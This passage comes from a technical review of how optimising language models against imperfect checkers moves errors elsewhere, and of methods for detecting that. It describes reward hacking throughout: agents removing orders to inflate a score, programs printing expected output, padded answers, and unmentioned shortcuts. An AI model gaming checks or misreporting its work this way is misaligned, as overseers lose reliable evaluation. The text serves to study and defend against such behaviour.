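The incomplete objective helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and the system can raise them a lot by giving up a little diversity and well-being. After the midpoint, the same exchange does more harm than good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that early gains are guaranteed if the objective includes the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of the shared resource, and if the system wastes nothing. The designer can then change the objective as other attributes become scarce.

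A second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually causes unlimited loss. Roughly, pushing any attribute further must eventually become impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute that the objective omits must be able to fall very low.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* links this problem to the economic one and cites several works that propose limiting optimization power to reduce the risk. The table of cases gives some support for that remedy, since captions lost most of their detail when the model was trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model.

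For a language model, which does not get tired, the shared budget may be the length of a response or the time available to write a program. In captions and factual answers, the main constraint seems to be the risk of error. Each added detail makes a caption more complete but could be wrong, so accuracy and detail compete even when the model has plenty of room to write.

OpenAI's policy against grading a model's reasoning and Google's practice of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning both resemble the fixed wage. The checker can measure whether the reasoning mentions a shortcut but not whether it is honest, and the reasoning needs to be honest to be useful for monitoring. If rewarding what the checker can measure makes the reasoning less honest, it may be better not to reward the reasoning at all.

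### What favours each outcome

Omission is likely when a checker punishes false statements and does not reward true ones enough. Suppose leaving out a true statement costs *o*, making a false one costs *f*, and the model thinks a statement has a probability *w* of being false. Including the statement is worthwhile only if

*w* < *o* / (*o* + *f*)

If omissions are not penalized, the model should leave out every statement it has any doubt about. This matches the results for captions trained only on fidelity and long answers trained only on truth. For the captions trained with different penalties, the rule correctly predicts the direction of the trade-off but not its size. The threshold was 50%, 44% and 43% in the three settings, so the last two should have produced similar results, but missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.92 per caption between them.

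As errors become rarer, removing each one tends to mean omitting more correct content. In a smaller test by Wang and Lai, Qwen3-VL-8B captioned 100 images and CLOSE checked the longer list of nouns. Refusing 20% of the nouns removed 67 hallucinations and 128 real objects, or about two real objects per hallucination. Raising the share refused from 35% to 40% removed four more hallucinations and another 164 real objects, or 41 per hallucination.

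Errors disappear only when the same change prevents both the errors the checker catches and those it misses. Toxic text is the clearest example, because a harmless continuation avoids both explicit and implied insults. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, these two goals support each other. Fluency in African-American English competed with them and got much worse under steering.

Errors stay where they are when they earn no more reward than correct work and nothing corrects them, as with the wrong programs that passed leaky tests. About 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong. In the simplest version of the growth model, that share starts to grow only at one half, though a real model's threshold could be lower.

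Errors move in two ways. One is substitution, where the model still has to produce something in place of the blocked error. After CLOSE rejected "toaster", the model still had to name an appliance to finish the sentence. The other is exploitation, where an error the checker accepts earns more than an honest attempt. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability *h* and a trick always works, the trick's advantage is 1 − *h*, which is largest on difficult tasks. The "python" runs, the padded explanations and the unmentioned shortcuts fit this second pattern.

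The coding agents that built the data table do not fit clearly into either group. They could have earned the same reward by putting the code in the library, but it was probably easier to write functions directly into the page that the tests operated. An error that a checker accepts may therefore spread because it takes less work, even when the model is capable of an honest solution.

### Cases that fit badly

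The X-ray report results are the hardest to explain. Training on RadGraph F1 halved the reports' length, although that score penalizes missing findings. If the rule for omissions applies, the model was too unsure of most details for them to be worth including, but Gundersen and colleagues did not measure its confidence. Training on GLEU, which only compares word sequences, improved medical accuracy, although the reallocation models would lead us to expect it to suffer. Matching a radiologist's wording apparently required the right findings, but this is clear only in hindsight.

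The amount of displacement also varies for no obvious reason. The same captioning model, with the same list and setting, had a displacement ratio of 0.36 on one set of images and 0.05 on another. The damage from the sufficiency checker varied more than tenfold between runs, from 0.218 to 0.017. The conditions above can suggest which way errors are likely to go, but not how many will move.

The three models are also little help in predicting when an exploit will appear. In the train experiment, lists became common only after about 250 steps, and some of the biases planted in a judge were never exploited. Hack bias grows with the number of accepted errors, so it has almost no effect while they are rare. The first few accepted errors depend on what the model being trained happens to try, which none of the three models covers.

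## How to detect displacement

Developers cannot yet predict when a model will start to exploit its checker, so they have to measure whether errors have moved. Every method that works uses information about correctness from outside the checker, and each one misses the errors that this information does not cover.

### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what a training record can reveal about accepted errors. The record alone cannot even show that such errors exist. Two runs could have the same starting model, checker and random choices, even though every response the checker accepts is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second.

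1. Both runs begin with the same prompt, and the model writes the same response.
2. The checker gives the same verdict, because it is the same program reading the same text.
3. Training makes the same change to the model.
4. The next step therefore starts from the same point in both runs, and so does every later one.

The two records are identical, so a monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm in both runs or in neither. It either gives a false alarm in the first run or misses the errors in the second (Proposition 4.1).

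Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not reveal which ones. If a labelling marks some accepted responses as correct and the rest as wrong, swapping every label gives a second labelling, and both contain errors and fit the record. A monitor's guess about any given response is wrong under one of the two labellings, so its chance of error is at least one half under at least one of them (Proposition 4.2).

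The same swap limits attempts to control training. An update that makes wrong responses rarer under one labelling makes correct responses rarer under the other, so no rule based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses (Proposition 4.3).

A penalty for drifting from the original model has this weakness too. Moya and colleagues show that if the drift, measured as KL divergence, is K, the probability of an accepted error can change by at most √(K/2), which is 10 percentage points when K is 0.02. The probability could rise or fall within that limit.

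The proofs assume that the checker stays the same throughout training and that nothing else provides information about correctness. They also assume that the checker accepts every correct response, but dropping this assumption only adds possibilities that fit the record, so the limits still hold.

Readers can sometimes find errors by reading the responses in the record. This is consistent with the proofs because those readers use knowledge from outside the record. For example, a reader who knows arithmetic can rule out any labelling in which 2 + 2 = 5 is correct.

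### Testing the checker before training

Developers can look for a checker's gaps before any model has learned to use them. One way is *fuzzing*, which means giving a program many deliberately faulty inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a procedure for checkers:

1. Collect tasks with known answers.
2. Alter the answers in specific ways, for example by adding a second, contradictory answer or by writing a program that prints the expected text without computing it.
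3. Give each altered answer to the checker and to a stricter version of it.
4. Inspect the wrong answers that only the first one accepts, repair the checker and repeat the test with new alterations.

The paper tests this on checkers with deliberate bugs. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured requests to another program) and 56% of wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none. These rates depend on which bugs the experiment included, so the repairs that worked are more informative. A mathematical checker that took the first number in a response accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more exactly reduced it to zero.

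The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right value appeared somewhere in the text but not as the final answer. Another open-source tool accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. A low rate of accepted errors therefore means little unless the checker can read its inputs.

Fuzzing takes little compute, and these experiments ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. Its main weakness is that it treats the stricter checker's verdicts as correct. It misses any error that both checkers accept or that nobody thinks to generate. The stricter checker may also reject correct answers in unusual formats.

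In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoids the need for a stricter checker by making changes whose effect on correctness is certain. Adding a period after a correct answer leaves it correct, and adding 1 to a correct number makes it wrong. Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 answers, collected 307,420 verdicts from four mathematical checkers, and calculated the error rate for each category.

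The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten correct answers. For one checker, 93.0% of the rejections involved only spaces and punctuation, which are easy to fix.

Categories also show where accepted errors are. One checker accepted 16.0% of the answers that were off by one. It accepted none of these errors below 10,000 and all of them from 10,000 up, which makes it the kind of checker that Gupta and Joshi's survey describes. The cutoff is at 10,000 because the checker allows a relative difference of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. The 16.0% is the share of Xin's test answers that were 10,000 or more (206 of 1,287), so a different set of problems could have given any figure from zero to 100%.

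Xin counts crashes separately from rejections, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to reject them all. This audit also needs few resources, but it includes no training runs, and models may rarely write the altered answers. It can therefore show which errors a reward would favour, but not whether a model will learn to make them.

Checkers for agents' work are harder to audit this way, because the output may be a set of files rather than a single answer. *Veritas* (2026) has an AI auditor read the checker's code and suggest flaws, but counts a flaw only after a counterexample has produced a wrong verdict from the real checker. To test the auditor, the researchers also gave it a correct checker and one with a planted flaw. The official checkers of six benchmarks were more often too lenient than too strict. One checker for a genetics task did not penalize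 genes that an answer listed by mistake, so a model could pad its list without lowering its score.

### Held-out checkers

During training, developers can run a panel of held-out checkers on saved inputs at regular intervals. The checkers should work in different ways, and their versions should not change. Displacement may be occurring if the training checker accepts more and more outputs while the panel's scores stall or fall. Such a panel might have revealed the rising error rate in the arithmetic training loop, where the checker's own estimate stayed near 3%.

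SpecBench's hidden test suites are held-out checkers of this kind. To separate displacement from residue, developers also need the panel's results for the original model. They must not use the panel to decide which version of the model to keep, because choosing the version with the best panel score optimizes against the panel too.

The main problem is that a panel of language models similar to the training checker may share its blind spots, so the new errors may fool all of them. A panel can also flag correct outputs as errors. In the experiment on leaky tests, Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from one family of models that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The share judged truly wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang corrected the audit's rules. Some failures were ambiguous. If programs from every run failed the same extra test, the test might be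 faulty, or the models might have made the same mistake.

Developers should therefore test the panel itself. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 checkers for robots and finds that verdicts that take less time and fewer resources are generally weaker evidence of whether the robot did its task. It describes three tests of a checker: how well it agrees with human labels, how well a robot trained on it performs, and how accurate it remains when something searches for its errors. For a held-out panel, people need to label some of the trained model's outputs as well as the original model's, because the trained model may make different mistakes.

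### Blind judging and how many items it takes

A judge with wider coverage than the checker can directly count the errors that the checker does not cover, as in Wang and Lai's blind comparison of captions. Using the same inputs before and after optimization ensures that a change in the inputs isn't mistaken for a change in the model. Hiding which version produced each output keeps the judge from favouring one.

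This can take many judgments, because uncovered errors are often rare. To detect a rise from rate *a* to rate *b*, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. In the caption test, the error rate among unlisted nouns rose from 4.9% to 6.7%. The term in square brackets is then about 0.109 and the squared difference is 0.000324, so each group needs about 2,640 items. Detecting half that rise, from 4.9% to 5.8%, would take about 9,800 items per group.

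The formula assumes independent items, but nouns from the same caption are related. A model that misreads a kitchen as a workshop may invent several tools at once. With *m* items per caption and a correlation of *r* between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The captions had about six unlisted nouns each. If the correlation were 0.1, each group would need about 4,000 nouns rather than 2,640. Comparing the two captions of each picture recovers some of the lost precision, because a picture that is hard to describe tends to cause errors in both.

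An error rate can rise because a model makes more errors or because it makes fewer correct statements, so the judge should count errors and correct statements separately. The separate counts also help show whether the model is leaving out correct information.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two checkers can provide a rough estimate of how many errors both have missed. Suppose one finds 60 errors and the other finds 50, with 30 in common. The second checker found half of the first one's errors. If it also finds half of all the errors, its 50 imply a total of 100:

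60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the checkers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so about 20 remain undetected. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the two checkers find errors independently. This is usually false, because some errors are obvious to both and others are invisible to both. Suppose there are 40 more errors that neither checker can recognise. The three counts do not change, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 140 and 60 errors are unseen. When checkers share blind spots, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

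False alarms have the opposite effect. If ten of each checker's findings were false and the checkers had none of these in common, the correct calculation would be 50 × 40 / 30, or about 67 errors. Someone therefore has to verify the findings first. Planting known errors among the outputs can also show how often the checkers miss the same ones, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

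### Running outputs against a reference

For code and simulated tasks, developers can run the output and compare its behaviour with that of a trusted solution, as Rajan did with bug fixes. This can find errors that a language model would miss when reading the code. The comparison needs a working reference and inputs that expose the differences. Someone also has to judge whether each difference is an error, because many of those Rajan found were harmless.

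A similar method can distinguish a manipulated score from an honest failure. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had agents match orders with delivery records. The agent's visible score was the fraction of orders on its list that it had marked complete. A program replayed every recorded action, reversed any known form of manipulation in the final state and recalculated the score.

Suppose two agents each get three of six orders right and score 1.0. The first worked on all six but made mistakes in three, while the second removed three orders from its list. Simply comparing score with true progress would give the same result for both. When the program puts the removed orders back, the second agent's score falls to 0.5, while the first agent's score stays at 1.0 because there is no manipulation to reverse.

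The environment must reproduce every action exactly, which is difficult if an agent uses the internet. The program can also reverse only the forms of manipulation its designer described, and it cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

### Random audits

Auditing a sample of outputs can find kinds of error that nobody anticipated, if the auditor can recognise them. The sample has to be random, because people who choose what to inspect tend to look where they already expect problems. It should include outputs that every checker accepted.

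If auditors inspect *n* random outputs and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 outputs. Showing that errors have increased requires auditing both versions, and the sample-size formula above applies again.

Developers can audit suspicious outputs more often than others if they adjust the error count to match. Suppose they inspect half of the suspicious outputs and a tenth of the rest. Each error they find in the first group then counts as two, and each error in the second counts as ten. The estimated total number of errors is right on average as long as every output had some chance of selection. The large weights make the estimate noisy, though, since one extra error found in the second group raises it by ten.

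The main resource needed to detect displacement is expert time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to save some of that time on difficult mathematics, where few solutions are valid. One part of the system searches a solution for possible errors, and another decides whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Experts then review only the solutions that pass.

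If a fraction *p* of solutions are valid, and the filter rejects a fraction *T* of the invalid ones and *F* of the valid ones, the number of reviews for each valid solution found is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*) / [*p*(1 − *F*)]

On one set of competition problems, with *F* at no more than 5%, a vote among repeated judgments by the same model rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions. The two-part system rejected 70.4%, or 89.6% after further training. If 5% of solutions are valid, people would have to review about 13 solutions for each valid one with the vote, 7 with the two-part system, and 3 with the further-trained system. Across all the tests, the two-part system reduced reviews of invalid solutions by an average of 46%, or 57% with further training.

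A filter that helps experts find valid solutions can distort a count of errors, because the experts never see the errors it removes. The filter also has blind spots. To measure displacement, auditors need to see a random sample of what the filter rejected as well as what it passed.

### Detectors that read transcripts

Coding agents produce long transcripts of their commands and reasoning, and developers can have a language model read these for signs of reward hacking. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well this works using TRACE, a benchmark of 517 transcripts. Of these, 249 are honest and the rest contain one or more of 54 kinds of hack. An AI agent wrote the transcripts and software engineers checked them.

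The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one transcript at a time and 63% when it saw several together. These scores are F1 averages over the hacked and honest transcripts, though the paper sometimes calls them the share of hacks detected. Comparison probably helps because an unusual shortcut stands out beside honest attempts.

The models were better at spotting altered tests than hacks that can only be recognized by understanding what the user wanted. They often excused a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result. The three best models agreed on 90.9% of verdicts and all made many mistakes, so they probably missed many of the same hacks.

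Newer results depend on the test data. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined TRACE with other collections and tested six inexpensive models. The two best were right about 93% of the time overall. On TRACE and MALT, another collection of agent transcripts, the four strongest models with complete results were right 76% to 83% of the time, 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other collections. These figures are accuracies, so they do not show how much detectors have improved since the original TRACE test.

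Finding the exact commands that make up a hack is even harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) inserted hacks into 169 real transcripts, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.9%.

Some transcripts may not contain enough information to judge. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a model on 40 transcripts. The model was given each transcript and the final result, but no records from the computer that ran the task. It was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. According to Kezendirane, BenchShield's own method, which uses such records, was right 96% of the time.

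A model's internal activations can also help reveal hacks. The detector in *hacktrace* (2026) combines them with features of the model's code. Given a hack and an honest solution to the same problem, it ranked the hack more suspicious 99.7% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a language model reading the transcript. This was on the detector's own test set, so it may do worse on new kinds of hack.

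New kinds of hack matter most for displacement. In Kezendirane's order-matching task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine of 14 attempts at known exploits and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. Kezendirane then tested an exploit that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent raised its score by adding unnecessary orders to its list and completing them. Gemini flagged none of the first five cases and none of 25 new ones, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. Its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress, which should have covered this exploit.

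A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 cases and none of 25 similar-looking honest ones. But its explanations described actions that had not happened, so it had not correctly identified the exploit.

A transcript detector also has limited coverage. If a model switches from familiar hacks to unfamiliar ones, the detector's count may fall while the actual number of hacks rises. Detectors are more useful for choosing which transcripts to audit than for counting hacks.

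### Using audits to correct training

Audits can also reduce accepted errors during training. The method that Moya and colleagues propose, *projected audit correction*, adjusts each update:

1. Training calculates *g*, the direction in which changing the model raises the acceptance rate fastest.
2. Auditors label some of the accepted responses as correct or wrong. These labels provide an estimate of *h*, the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest.
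3. The method removes the part of *h* that points along *g*.
4. It multiplies what is left by a strength λ and subtracts it from the usual update.

The third step prevents the correction from lowering the acceptance rate. Suppose the model has two parameters, *g* is (1, 0), *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and λ is 2. The part of *h* that remains is (0, 0.8). The table shows how fast each quantity changes under three updates.

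| Update | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training, (1, 0) | +1.00 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Correction without step 3, (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.20 | −1.40 | +1.20 |
| Projected correction, (1, −1.6) | +1.00 | −0.68 | +1.68 |

With the projected correction, acceptance rises as fast as in usual training. Accepted responses are either correct or wrong, so every reduction in accepted errors becomes an equal gain in correct responses. Theorem 5.1 states that accepted errors fall if

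λ‖*h*⊥‖² > *h* · *g*

where *h*⊥ is the part of *h* left after step 3. Here the condition is 0.64λ > 0.6, so λ must be above about 0.94. The theorem assumes that audits cover every accepted error the model might make. Auditing some of them can be enough if reducing those errors also reduces the rest.

The researchers first tested this on contextual bandits, simplified problems in which a model chooses from a fixed set of responses to each prompt. Usual training made accepted errors more common. Projected correction reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses throughout. Without the third step, correction initially reduced both accepted errors and correct responses. Many accepted errors remained when the auditors covered only a small fraction of the possible responses. When the model was a neural network, wider coverage brought accepted errors close to zero.

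The next experiments used the digit-replacement task in which a language model learned to satisfy a checker that read only the last two digits. In the experiments with partial auditing, each accepted response was audited with a fixed probability, and the errors found were weighted to account for the responses that were not audited. The table shows results on new prompts, averaged over five runs for the trained models.

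| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Checker only | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without step 3 | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without step 3 | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

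Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took 72 audits per run instead of 293. The third step made learning faster but did not improve the final result. When the researchers audited every accepted response, 85.0% of responses were correct after five of the 20 rounds with the third step, compared with 65.6% without it.

This is strong evidence that a modest amount of true feedback can stop an exploit that the checker rewards. It is less clear that the method would be practical for a large model. Even 72 audits covered more than a fifth of the 320 responses in a run, and real training can involve millions. The task also provided perfect labels, and every accepted response had a chance of being audited. If auditors miss the same errors as the checker, the correction won't train the model to avoid them.

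### A protocol for telling the outcomes apart

1. Before training, audit the checker by category. List the errors it accepts, and decide how large a rise in uncovered errors would matter.
2. Save a fixed set of inputs and the original model's outputs. Use the sample-size formula to decide how many are needed.
3. Train a control model from the same starting point for the same number of steps, using a better checker. If no better checker exists, use an equally long run without the pressure under study. For a method that only filters or blocks outputs, the unfiltered model is the control.
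4. Generate new outputs for the saved inputs. Mix the versions and have a judge with wider coverage count covered errors, uncovered errors and correct statements without knowing which version produced each output.
5. Audit a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including outputs it found correct, and adjust the counts for its mistakes.
6. Compare the counts using the table below. Omission can occur together with any of the other outcomes.

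| Result, when covered errors have fallen | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| More uncovered errors than in both the original and the control | Displacement |
| More than in the original, but as many as in the control | Probably an effect of training in general |
| No change, with an interval narrow enough to exclude the rise chosen in step 1 | Residue |
| No clear change, with a wide interval | Undecided |
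| Fewer uncovered errors than in the original | Removal beyond the checker's coverage |
| Fewer correct statements than in both the original and the control | Omission |
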